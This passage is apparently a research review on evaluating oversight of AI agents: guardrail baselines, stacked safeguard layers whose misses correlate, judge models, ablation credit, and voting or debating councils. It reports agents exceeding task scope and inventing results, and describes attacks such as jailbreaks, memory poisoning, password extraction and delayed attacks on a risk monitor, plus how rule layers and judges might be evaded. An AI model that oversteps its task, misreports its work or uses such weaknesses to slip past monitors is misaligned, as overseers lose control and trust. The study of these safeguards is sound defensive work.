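Hong and colleagues also tested two unguarded baselines on 300 medical-records tasks. In one, the agent wrote its own web requests with two generic tools, and 39% of runs were unsafe. In the other, it had eight special-purpose tools, and 23% were unsafe. Better tools therefore cut unsafe runs by 16 percentage points without any guardrail, although the exact figure is uncertain because nearly 10% of the runs with generic tools had an unknown outcome. The choice of baseline also affects how much more useful the guarded agent appears.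 It completed 67% of the tasks, against 59% for the unguarded agent with special-purpose tools and 64% for the one with generic tools. Only the gain over the agent with special-purpose tools was statistically significant.

### Judging gains and losses in pairs

An overall rate can hide tasks that the oversight made worse. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested a set of 15 safety instructions that they derived from records of past failures. The software loads the relevant instructions before a coding agent acts. This is guidance rather than a gate, since the software doesn't intercept anything, but the same method of comparison works for both.

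The study used 100 tasks, each with one step meant to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. The agent, Claude Code running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the instructions and three times without. Every run began in a fresh copy of the same software environment, so no run could inherit changes from an earlier one. The share of runs with abnormal behaviour, such as exceeding the task's scope or reporting invented results, fell from 69.0% (207 of 300) without the instructions to 26.7% (80 of 300) with them.

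Dai and Wang then compared the two conditions task by task. Abnormal behaviour occurred only without the instructions in 41 tasks, only with them in 3, under both conditions in 33, and under neither in 23. The usual significance test for paired results uses only the 44 tasks where the results differed between conditions.

Three reviewers also judged what the instructions had changed in each of the 300 guided runs.

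| Effect of the instructions | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safety gain, no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Safety gain, some legitimate work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Legitimate work lost, no change in safety | 25 |
| Safety loss | 6 |
| Safety loss and legitimate work lost | 1 |

Dai and Wang summarise this as 129 safety gains and 32 adverse effects, but 25 of the 32 are cases of lost work in which safety did not change. On safety alone, there were 129 gains and seven losses, a net gain of 122 runs. This is close to the fall of 127 in abnormal runs, which suggests that the reviewers' judgements were broadly right. Legitimate work was lost in 55 runs, 29 of which also count among the 129 safety gains.

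The main weakness is that the reviewers could tell which runs had the instructions, because the text appeared in the records. The three reviewers agreed closely, but their agreement could reflect a shared expectation that the instructions would help. A guided run was also not a replay of any particular unguided run, so the reviewers had to use three other attempts at the same task to judge what would have happened without the instructions.

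### Removing the oversight or replacing the agent

A tester can also keep the oversight and replace the agent, which shows how much of the system's safety and usefulness depends on the model. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) reports both this comparison and the usual one for an assistant to electricity grid operators. A language model chooses analysis tools for a simulation of the Greek transmission network. A governance layer, written in ordinary code, permits only listed tools, limits the number of steps and requires an operator's approval for any action with side effects. It also takes every number in an answer from the tools' results.

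The first baseline removed the governance layer and kept the model. The second kept the layer and replaced the model with a program that picks tools by fixed rules. Each version completed 354 runs, of which 186 were routine analysis tasks.

| | Full system | Model without the layer | Layer without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved side effect | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Right tools chosen (routine tasks) | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
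| Routine tasks completed | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |

The system complied with the approval rule equally well with or without a language model, so this protection came from the layer. The model made the system more useful, raising completion of routine tasks by 15 points. Comparing the system only with the bare agent could not have shown this.

The 45 unapproved actions account for every run that required approval. In 36 of those runs the request was an ordinary one, which the test software approved on the operator's behalf when the full system requested approval, so nearly the same actions would have taken place with or without the layer. In those 36 runs the layer gave the operator a chance to refuse. How much harm this prevents depends on how often a real operator would refuse, which may not be often, given how readily people approve prompts.

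The first baseline also differed from the full system in more than oversight. It gave the model raw data and different instructions for reporting numbers, and many of the other 168 tasks required a structured response that only the layer could produce. Over all 354 runs, the full system succeeded 94.1% of the time, compared with 29.1% without the layer, but much of that gap comes from the scoring. Mylonas and colleagues therefore compare usefulness only on the routine tasks.

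They also switched off one control at a time, which better isolates the effect of each layer. Without the approval step, all 45 actions again went ahead unapproved, while the measures for the other controls stayed the same. Without the request-format check, 18 of 36 malformed requests ran. Removing two of the controls on numbers left unsupported figures in 9 of 132 answers. Removing the entire layer left them in 94 of 186 routine runs, so the whole layer can have a much larger effect than a test of one or two parts suggests.

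### When the agent's structure changes too

Adding oversight often means reorganising the agent, for example by splitting a task among several models or requiring answers in a fixed format. These changes can shift a safety score by themselves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how safety scores change with the scaffold, the software that organises how a model works through a task, using six models and 60,112 scored answers. Its four benchmarks consisted of questions and requests, not actions with tools, and covered social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

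Gringras compared direct answers with three scaffolds. One let the model reason in a loop with simple tools such as a calculator, and the average safety score fell by 0.8 points. Another added a critic, which is a form of oversight, and the score also fell by 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer each part separately, and then combined the answers. It had no oversight, and the score fell by 7.3 points.

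Part of the drop occurred because most of the questions were multiple-choice and the splitting step usually removed the answer options, so the model worked on each part without seeing the options. When Gringras restored them on a sample of 200 questions, four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. Much of the drop therefore reflects what the benchmark could measure under this scaffold rather than a change in how safe the models were.

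Question format affected the results even without a scaffold that splits up the question. Gringras gave five models the same items as multiple-choice and as open-ended questions. The share of non-sycophantic answers was 33.7% for multiple-choice questions and 53.3% for open-ended ones. On a test of general knowledge, the models did better on multiple-choice questions, with 85.4% correct compared with 76.2% on open-ended ones. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect both format and scoring. Revising the analysis can also change the gaps. On the bias benchmark, the gap was 16.2 points in *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, and is 4.8 points in the October 2026 version of the paper.

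A tester who compares a bare agent with a reorganised one that has oversight would attribute all such shifts to the oversight. To avoid this, the tester can use the always-allow gate as the baseline, keeping the same division of work, prompts and answer format but making the reviewing step approve everything. Any difference between this baseline and the version with real review then comes from the reviewer's decisions. The tester should repeat this for each model, because the same restructuring can have opposite effects on different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8.

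## What a further layer adds when layers make the same mistakes

A new layer adds safety only by catching what the existing layers miss. In Anthropic's coding study, for example, human review added almost nothing to auto mode, which had already blocked nearly every command the testers rejected.

### The multiplication argument

The usual argument for stacking layers is that their miss rates multiply. If one layer misses 10% of harmful actions and a second misses 10% of those that get past the first, only 1% get past both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) extends the argument to ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion cases, but if they always fail in the same cases, they fail together one time in ten, as often as a single safeguard.

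Two layers are independent if knowing that one missed an action doesn't change the chance that the other missed it too. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint miss rate (the share of harmful actions that every layer lets through) for two layers that judge the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates of the two layers alone, and φ is the correlation between their misses. When φ is zero, the joint miss rate is the product p₁p₂. For two layers that each miss 10%, a correlation of 0.5 raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5%, so the second layer catches 45% of what the first one misses instead of 90%.

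*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), a research agenda for data systems that agents operate, lists as a key unanswered question whether the layers around agents fail independently enough for stacking them to give real assurance.

### Two pairs of layers compared

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of them harmful. One of the five layers was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The other four were judges, language models that read a proposed action and decide whether it may run. Three were Claude models and the fourth was recorded as GPT-5.5. Each layer judged every action separately, so the study could directly count the harmful actions that more than one layer missed.

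| | Rule layer and Claude Opus | Claude Haiku and Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates alone | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.1% (about 6 actions) |
| Observed joint miss rate | 1.3% (7 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Opus alone missed 59 harmful actions. The rule layer caught 52 of them (88%), close to its catch rate for all harmful actions (87%). Haiku caught only 30 (51%), although it caught nearly 90% of all harmful actions. Adding the rule layer to Opus therefore raised the catch rate by 9.3 percentage points, while adding Haiku raised it by 5.4, even though Haiku is more accurate than the rule layer.

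These figures count requests for human review as catches. Yang repeated the analysis counting them as misses, which reversed several other conclusions but not this contrast.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Yang added a DeepSeek model as a fifth judge on two of the three sets of actions, and its misses overlapped with the Claude judges' misses about as much as the Claude judges' misses overlapped with each other. The overlap also limits larger panels. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent ones.

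### Counting equivalent layers

To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' solo miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁ × p₂). A stack of k independent layers that each miss a share g has a joint miss rate of g to the power k. The formula solves this for k, so n is the number of such layers that would let through as much as the real stack does.

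For the two pairs in the table:

- Rule layer and Opus: g = √(0.134 × 0.105) = 0.119, so n = ln(0.0125) ÷ ln(0.119) = 2.06.
- Haiku and Opus: g = 0.105, so n = ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.105) = 1.32.

The rule layer and the judge are worth about two independent layers, and the two judges about one and a third. A value slightly above two means that the misses coincided a little less often than chance predicts, but the rule layer and the judge had only seven joint misses, so the 95% interval is wide, from 1.72 to 2.48. The interval for the two judges is 1.16 to 1.49. Across all the pairs and both ways of counting requests for review, two judges were worth 1.21 to 1.57 layers, and the rule layer with one judge 1.80 to 2.13.

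The lowest possible value of n is not always one. If two layers overlap completely, the joint miss rate equals the smaller of their solo miss rates, so the floor is

floor = ln(smallest solo miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

The floor, which is the score for complete overlap, is 1.00 for the two judges and 1.06 for the rule layer with Opus, but it rises quickly as the solo rates move apart. Yang also tested a list of 50 forbidden patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions. Paired with a judge, the list scored between 1.91 and 1.97, close to the 2 expected from independent layers, but the floor for these pairs is already between 1.83 and 1.88. A fairer comparison divides the score's distance above the floor by the distance from the floor to the number of layers, which gives zero for complete overlap and one for independence. On this scale, the rule layer with Opus scores 1.06 and the two judges score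 0.32.

Yang's data don't prove that the rule layer is independent of the judges. A test failed to establish independence within limits set in advance, mainly because there were too few joint misses. The result was weaker on 558 risky shell scripts that another team had collected, where pairs of a rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49 on the same scale, still well above the 0.11 to 0.19 for pairs of judges. The data also don't cover attackers who adapt to the layers. Someone who knew the rules could write a harmful command that matches none of them and then look for a version that the judge also accepts.

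An independent layer also adds little if it catches few harmful actions. The rule layer's developers tuned it on one of the three sets of actions. On a held-out set about cloud services and similar infrastructure, which its rules were not written for, it missed 46 of 87 harmful actions. Even if its mistakes were fully independent of its partner's, a layer like that would let through about half of the harmful actions its partner misses.

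### Why solo accuracy misleads

Suppose a company already runs the three Claude judges and wants to add a fourth layer. If requests for human review count as misses, the three judges together let through 32 of Yang's 560 harmful actions. The candidates for the fourth layer compare as follows.

| Added layer | Miss rate alone | Catches among the 32 | Joint misses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 judge | 9.8% | 13 | 19 |
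| Rule layer with an extra rule pack | 11.1% | 28 | 4 |
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 28 | 4 |
| List of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2 | 30 |

The most accurate candidate catches less than half as many of the remaining actions as the rule layer. Accuracy still matters, because the list of 50 patterns works the same way as the rule layer but misses most harmful actions and adds almost nothing.

The rule pack is the clearest example of a change that improves one layer without catching anything the other layers miss. It added rules for cloud services, which let the rule layer on its own catch 16 more actions and cut its miss rate by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%. But whichever three of the four judges it was combined with, the pack caught none of the actions they had let through. Nearly all the newly caught actions came from the held-out set, and all four judges had already caught every one of those.

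The pack also lowered the number of equivalent layers for the rule layer with the GPT-5.5 judge, from 1.96 to 1.71 on the held-out set, although the joint misses stayed at seven. The rule layer had improved only on actions the judge already caught, so those seven made up a larger share of its remaining misses. A fall in the number of equivalent layers therefore doesn't mean the stack became less safe, and the joint misses are the better first check when deciding whether to install such a pack.

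A large gain in solo accuracy can leave a stack's results unchanged, as it did here. But this is one pack with few new catches, so it doesn't show that extra rules are generally redundant.

### Shared difficulty or a shared blind spot

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard for any judge to recognise, or because both models have the same weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies a 1980s model by Eckhardt and Lee to AI systems that check each other's work. In this model, if some inputs are harder for both checkers, they fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates predicts, even if they work entirely separately. Knight and Leveson found such joint failures in 1986 among 27 programs written independently to the same specification, and two studies in 2026 found them among programs written by AI models.

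An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 10% of harmful actions are hard to catch, and each of two judges misses 70% of these and 4% of the rest. On any given action, whether one judge misses it doesn't affect whether the other does.

- Each judge misses 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 10.6% of all harmful actions.
- Both miss 0.10 × 0.70² + 0.90 × 0.04² = 5.0%.

These are almost the same figures as Yang found for Haiku and Opus. But a shared blind spot could also produce them, for instance if both models had learned from similar data to treat any command that looks like routine maintenance as safe. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the actions are hard to judge because the text doesn't show what they will affect, a different model will probably miss them as well, and the judges need more information. If the models share a blind spot, a layer that works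 differently may catch what they miss.

To separate the two explanations, a tester needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the pair being studied. Yang scored each action by how many of the other layers missed it. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 54% to 62% of the joint misses beyond those expected from independent layers, depending on how requests for review were counted. Including the rule layer lowered the share to between 32% and 48%. Even the higher figures are hard to interpret, because the other judges may share the pair's blind spot, and the score would then count it as difficulty.

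Yang also tested whether the judges shared a blind spot for commands disguised by encoding or similar tricks. Pairs of judges both missed disguised commands less often than undisguised ones, but no pair both missed more than three disguised commands, so the test could have detected only a strong effect.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a cleaner measure of difficulty in their study of seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a chatbot comply with a harmful request. For each request, they measured how often an attack succeeded against the model without any safeguard. Accounting for this success rate removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards on one model (leaving out one safeguard that blocked nearly everything), but only 34% on a second. They also ran the same attack repeatedly on the first model with no safeguard, and the results of two such runs had a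 correlation of 0.62. Correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, so the researchers could not attribute any of the overlap to how the safeguards work.

Yang's results suggest that how hard a harmful action is to catch depends on what is checking it. With requests for review counted as misses, all four language-model judges missed the same 19 harmful actions, but the rule layer, a list of text patterns, stopped 17 of them. A company can use this finding without knowing the cause by testing candidate layers on the actions its current stack misses.

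### Adding a layer first or removing it last

Testers commonly measure how much harm a layer prevents either by adding it to an otherwise unprotected agent or by removing it from the full stack and seeing how much worse the results become. Removing a layer gives the same figure as adding it last, since both compare the full stack with the stack minus that layer. Adding it to the unprotected agent can give a very different figure.

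When layers overlap, a layer's measured contribution is higher if it is added first than if it is removed from the full set. Haiku and Opus each catch 501 of Yang's 560 harmful actions alone, and together they catch 531, so removing either one loses only 30 catches. Those two losses sum to 60, although removing both layers would lose all 531 catches. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which three agents produce the same perfect answer. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so measuring by removal gives all three a contribution of zero.

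When layers depend on each other, the error goes the other way. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, tested a system for agents that work through a long series of tasks without supervision. Five modules around the agent keep information from one task to the next:

- An intake monitor checks where new work came from and whether it is authorised.
- A memory guard detects tampering with the agent's stored notes.
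- An arbiter compares what the agent reports with the record of its tool calls.
- A risk memory carries a risk score forward from earlier tasks.
- A governor blocks work or halts the agent when the score or certain counters exceed a limit.

The researchers wrote five types of attack, each aimed at one module, and ran 200 attacks of each type. In those aimed at the risk memory, a suspicious event is followed by several quiet tasks before the harmful step. The table gives success rates for all 1,000 attacks and for the 200 aimed at the risk memory.

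| Version | All attacks | Waiting attack |
|---|---|---|
| None of the five modules | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Risk memory only (a version whose score fades) | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| All five modules | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Without the intake monitor | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| Without the memory guard | 19.3% | 0.0% |
| Without the arbiter | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| Without the risk memory | 19.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the governor | 38.8% | 97.0% |

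The risk memory appears useless when it is added first, but removing it from the full architecture raises the attack success rate by 19.4 percentage points. The first comparison is not quite fair, because the version tested alone lets its score fade over time. However, the test without the governor used the full version, and the waiting attack still succeeded as often as with no modules. The risk memory only stores a score, which the governor has to act on. Without the risk memory, the governor lacks the earlier warning when the harmful step arrives.

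Both modules therefore get full credit for stopping the same attacks. The five removals raise the attack success rate by a total of 116 points, although the whole system lowers it by only 97.5. Wu and colleagues predicted that each removal would affect only the attack aimed at that module, and they found the dependency only because they tested every removal against every type of attack.

The size of each module's contribution also depends on the mix of attacks in the test. Each module appears to add at least 19 points because each type of attack makes up a fifth of the total. If waiting attacks made up 1% of real attacks, removing the risk memory would make a difference of about one point.

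One way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which averages a layer's contribution over every order in which the layers could be added. Haiku and Opus would each get credit for half of their 531 catches, and the risk memory and the governor would each get half of the credit for the waiting attack. The three identical agents would get a third each. Calculating the value exactly requires a result for every combination of layers, so five layers need 32 results. Wu and colleagues report seven of these for their modules in full form. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran all 32 combinations of five components of an agent (not oversight layers) and found 183 cases in which a component added more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Picking the best component at each step is then an unreliable way to build a stack, because a component that looks useless alone may be essential once others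 are added.

Which layer a company should install depends on the layers it already has, so a fair division of credit doesn't settle the choice. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) illustrates this with a system that answers questions from a document collection containing planted false passages. A layer that filters the retrieved passages improved the result by 0.435 when it was the only layer, but by only 0.148 when a second layer was already checking the answers.

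Removing a layer can also fail to measure how well it works. *MutMem* (2026) tested defences for an agent's memory. Without protection, poisoned entries reached the selection for 94 of 100 targets. The first defence removed all of them, so the last one had nothing to catch and contributed nothing in this test. The test doesn't show how well the last defence would work if the first failed.

A related problem arises when a layer sees only what an earlier one sends to it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) found that 16 of 19 layered defences measured contributions by removing or isolating components, and it examines why deletion alone is not enough for such a layer. In auto mode's classifier, for example, the second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flags. A tester who deletes the second stage must decide what happens to those actions. Blocking them all raises both the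 catch rate and the number of false holds, while allowing them all means the classifier stops nothing. The second stage's measured contribution depends on this choice, so the tester has to report the choice.

### Layers that almost never fail

Correlation is least informative for the best layers, which have the fewest misses. If one layer has no misses, the correlation φ is undefined because its formula divides by zero. If a layer has only a few misses, φ can be calculated, but it is weak evidence of how much the layers' misses overlap.

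Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, including a guard model, which is a classifier that screens both prompts and answers. Their main attack succeeded in 3% of attempts against the guard, compared with 65% to 75% against each of the other six. The correlation between the guard's failures and those of the other safeguards was between 0.01 and 0.11, which seems to suggest that the guard fails independently.

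However, a layer that misses 3 of 100 attacks and another that misses 72 should have about two misses in common if they are independent, and three if they overlap completely. The two cases differ by less than one attack, and complete overlap would give a correlation of only 0.11. Alotaibi and Ahmed found this correlation for the guard and a filter with these miss rates, so their figure is compatible with the filter missing everything that the guard misses.

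The guard's failures were also inconsistent between runs. On the second model, where it let through about 1% of attacks, the correlation between its failures in different runs was −0.01 for two pairs of runs and 0.70 for the third. If a layer's failures can't be reproduced from one run to the next, their correlation with another layer's failures isn't meaningful.

Layers that never catch anything cause the opposite problem. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all the safeguards the same 800 attack prompts, and two of the safeguards blocked none. The failures of these two had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because the unprotected model's own answer decided the outcome in both cases. Including the unprotected model in the comparison reveals this, because each of the two safeguards also had a correlation of 1 with it.

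Larger tests help, but the number of harmful actions needed grows quickly as joint misses become rarer. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful actions independently, together they miss one in 10,000, so a tester would need about 100,000 harmful actions to expect ten joint misses. On one of Yang's three sets, the rule layer paired with any one judge caught all 129 harmful actions. With no joint misses, the test gives only a lower bound on the number of equivalent layers, between 1.39 and 1.56 depending on the judge.

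Another option is to test the stack without its strongest layer. With the guard, 2% of attacks on Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack succeeded, too few to compare with a prediction. Without it, they predicted a success rate of 47% against the remaining six safeguards by counting the harmful requests for which separate attacks on each safeguard had all succeeded. When they attacked the six together, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The prediction overstated the benefit of stacking, at 17 points instead of 7, even though it allowed for overlap between the safeguards. It could not account for safeguards affecting each other, for example when one changes the prompt that the model receives, or for an attacker who optimises against all six at once. The joint miss rate of a deployed stack therefore has to come from tests of the assembled stack, even when results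 for every layer are available.

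## Councils of agents against one agent

A council is a special case of stacked layers in which a voting rule combines several verdicts into one decision. The rule determines which kind of error the council reduces.

### Voting rules

Suppose that each of n members misses a share m of harmful actions and wrongly holds a share f of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. The last two columns give the results for three members, each with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-hold rate.

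| Rule for holding an action | Miss rate | False-hold rate | Misses | False holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any member can hold | mⁿ | 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Majority (two of three) | 3m²(1 − m) + m³ | 3f²(1 − f) + f³ | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All must agree to hold | 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ | fⁿ | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Under the first rule, a harmful action gets through only if all three members miss it (0.1³ = 0.1%), but a safe action also needs all three to pass it (0.95³ = 85.7%). A majority misses an action when exactly two members miss it (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 2.7%) or all three do (0.1%). If holding an action takes k of n votes, the false-hold rate is the sum of C(n, i) × fⁱ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from k to n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members. The miss rate is the same sum with m in place of f, for i from n − k + 1 to n. A council that requires unanimous *approval* before an action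 runs follows the first rule, not the third.

The majority rule looks best here because it reduces both errors, but much of that advantage depends on members making errors independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of harmful actions are hard to recognise, and each member misses 64% of those and 4% of the rest. A twentieth of safe actions look suspicious, and each member holds 62% of those and 2% of the rest. Overall, each member still misses 10% of harmful actions and holds 5% of safe ones. Each cell below shows misses, then false holds.

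| Rule for holding an action | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any member can hold | 0.1% / 14.3% | 2.6% / 10.3% | 10% / 5% |
| Majority | 2.8% / 0.7% | 7.5% / 3.5% | 10% / 5% |
| All must agree to hold | 27.1% / 0.01% | 19.9% / 1.2% | 10% / 5% |

The middle column is realistic. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if failures were independent. This ratio is 4.2 for each pair of members in the example, close to the 4.7 for the Claude Haiku and Opus judges in Yang's data. With this much overlap, a majority vote lowers the miss rate by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 7.2 if the members failed independently.

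The any-member rule still prevents about three quarters of one member's misses, but it doubles the false holds. A single model instructed to hold when in doubt, like the first stage of auto mode's classifier, can make a similar trade. The fair baseline for an any-member council is therefore one model tuned to the same false-hold rate.

### A council that judges whether a reply is safe

Most measurements of councils concern factual accuracy, but *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) includes a council that judges whether a chatbot's reply is safe to send. A customer-service chatbot had a password to keep secret, and one attack prompt extracted it in 11 of 50 attempts (22%). In the main test, six instances of GPT-3.5 Turbo judged each reply independently, and the chatbot wrote a new reply if too few approved.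 Of 1,000 approved replies, 32 leaked the password (3.2%).

Comparing 3.2% with 22% overstates the benefit. The chatbot wrote 1,137 replies in the main test, and the council rejected 137 of them, all but one correctly. So 168 replies (14.8%) contained a leak, and the council missed 32 of those, or 19%. In the earlier sample, a single checker missed 18% of leaks on average. If b is the share of replies that leak, the share of leaks among approved replies is

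b × m ÷ (b × m + (1 − b) × (1 − f))

With b at 14.8% and a single checker's measured miss rate (18.4%) and false-hold rate (4.7%), this also comes to 3.2%. The other five checkers therefore seem to have prevented almost no leaks, but they reduced false holds from 4.7% of safe replies to one in 969. The single checker's miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 11 leaking replies, each checked 50 times.

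Six checkers missed as much as one because the same leaks were hard for all of them to catch. Watts and Sokol say a reply needed four approvals out of six, but the predictions they report match their formula only if three were enough. With a threshold of three, independent checkers would have missed about 8% of leaks. Watts and Sokol's second prediction method gave each sampled reply its own approval rate, so that some leaks were harder to catch than others. It predicted leaks in 4.2% of approved replies, while the method that assumed independence predicted 2.2%. The actual rate was 3.2%.

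### What discussion adds to a vote

In a plain vote, members don't see each other's verdicts. In a discussion, which researchers usually call multi-agent debate, each member answers, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and may revise its own answer. After a few rounds, the members usually vote. The studies below used tasks with known answers, such as arithmetic or general knowledge, so they measure accuracy and reasoning rather than safety.

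*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion by comparing a vote on the members' first answers with the result after discussion, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |

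Voting scored higher than discussion even though it used fewer model calls. On the arithmetic questions, the Qwen agents scored 99% by voting on their first answers, but only 76% after two rounds in which each agent read the others' answers, and 67% after three. On a task closer to a safety judgement, choosing which of two chatbot replies people had preferred, the Llama agents scored 54.0% with discussion and 49.7% with a vote, but both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

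Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of belief. An agent has a total weight A spread over the possible answers, with a share p on the correct one. It reads N answers, each correct with probability p, and adds one unit of weight to each answer it reads. On average, the share on the correct answer becomes

(A × p + N × p) ÷ (A + N) = p

so discussion moves individual beliefs around without improving them on average. A vote, by contrast, magnifies a small lead. If five independent members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. The model assumes that agents only count answers, so it leaves out the main reason to expect discussion to work, which is that a member may recognise a better argument.

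*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) tested debate with 23 open-weight models. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of the majorities that were wrong in the first round, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Corrections outnumbered new errors. In a separate test of ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange, then stayed flat as discussion continued.

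In other settings, the new errors offset most of the corrections. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a vote over three samples with a two-agent debate on 300 questions that require combining several facts. With Llama 3.1 8B, the debate corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers and changed 37 of its right answers to wrong ones.

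| The three votes | Questions | Corrected by debate | Spoiled by debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two to one | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 |

Given these numbers, it may be better to start a discussion only when the votes are all different. When Hu and colleagues tried this, accuracy rose by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 points for a second model, Ministral 3 8B, compared with the better of voting and debate for each model. Both gains were small enough to be due to chance. This approach also loses the corrections to unanimous votes, which made up 17 of the 47 corrections. (Hu and colleagues put this share at 66%, but that matches their table only if two-to-one votes are included.) A safety council that worked this way would never discuss a harmful action that all its members had approved.

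Agents can also adopt an answer only because most of the others gave it. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that agents built on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters switched to the majority answer up to 85.5% of the time. In the worst configuration, reading other agents' reasoning destabilised 70.0% of answers that had been correct. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a single false claim planted in a group of collaborating agents could spread until most of the group relied on it.

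A checkpoint can limit this spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 agent configurations on shared tasks. Errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked without checking each other, and 4.4-fold when a central agent checked results before combining them.

### One agent with the same computing budget

If a council does better than a single answer from one model, the reason may be the extra computation. A fair baseline gives one model the same amount of computation. The model can use it to answer the same question several times and take the most common answer, a method known as self-consistency, or to reason for longer before answering once.

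The studies in the next table compare debate with self-consistency. Ferreira and colleagues allowed each method to generate nine answers. Hu and colleagues limited generation to 960 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per question. *MADIAVE* (2025), which used GPT-4o to infer unstated product attributes, allowed ten model calls.

| Study and task | One answer | Vote over samples | Debate |
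|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues, average of four tasks | 80.4% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hu and colleagues, multi-fact questions, Llama | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, multi-fact questions, Ministral | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Hu and colleagues, school maths, Llama | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Hu and colleagues, school maths, Ministral | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |
| *MADIAVE*, product attributes | 85.7% | 86.7% | 87.9% |

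In the largest of these studies, debate and a vote over nine samples each beat a single answer by four points. Debate did not win clearly in any of the rows, and the results on school maths show how badly either method can do with a small model. Ministral's vote scored 16 points lower than its single answer, which Hu and colleagues attribute to a sampling setting that was probably wrong for arithmetic. *MADIAVE* provides the best evidence for debate, which scored 1.2 points higher than voting.

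Even these comparisons do not fully equalize computation. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because each agent rereads the others' answers in every round. Debate also took 1.6 times as long. In Hu's study, debates typically used several times as many tokens as votes on the multi-fact questions, so Llama's 3.4-point gain from debate may partly reflect extra computation.

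Errors in the test software can also put debate at a disadvantage. Ferreira and colleagues found that some debate transcripts exceeded the model's input limit, and the serving software had cut them off without warning. Fixing this turned a 1.8-point deficit for debate into a tie.

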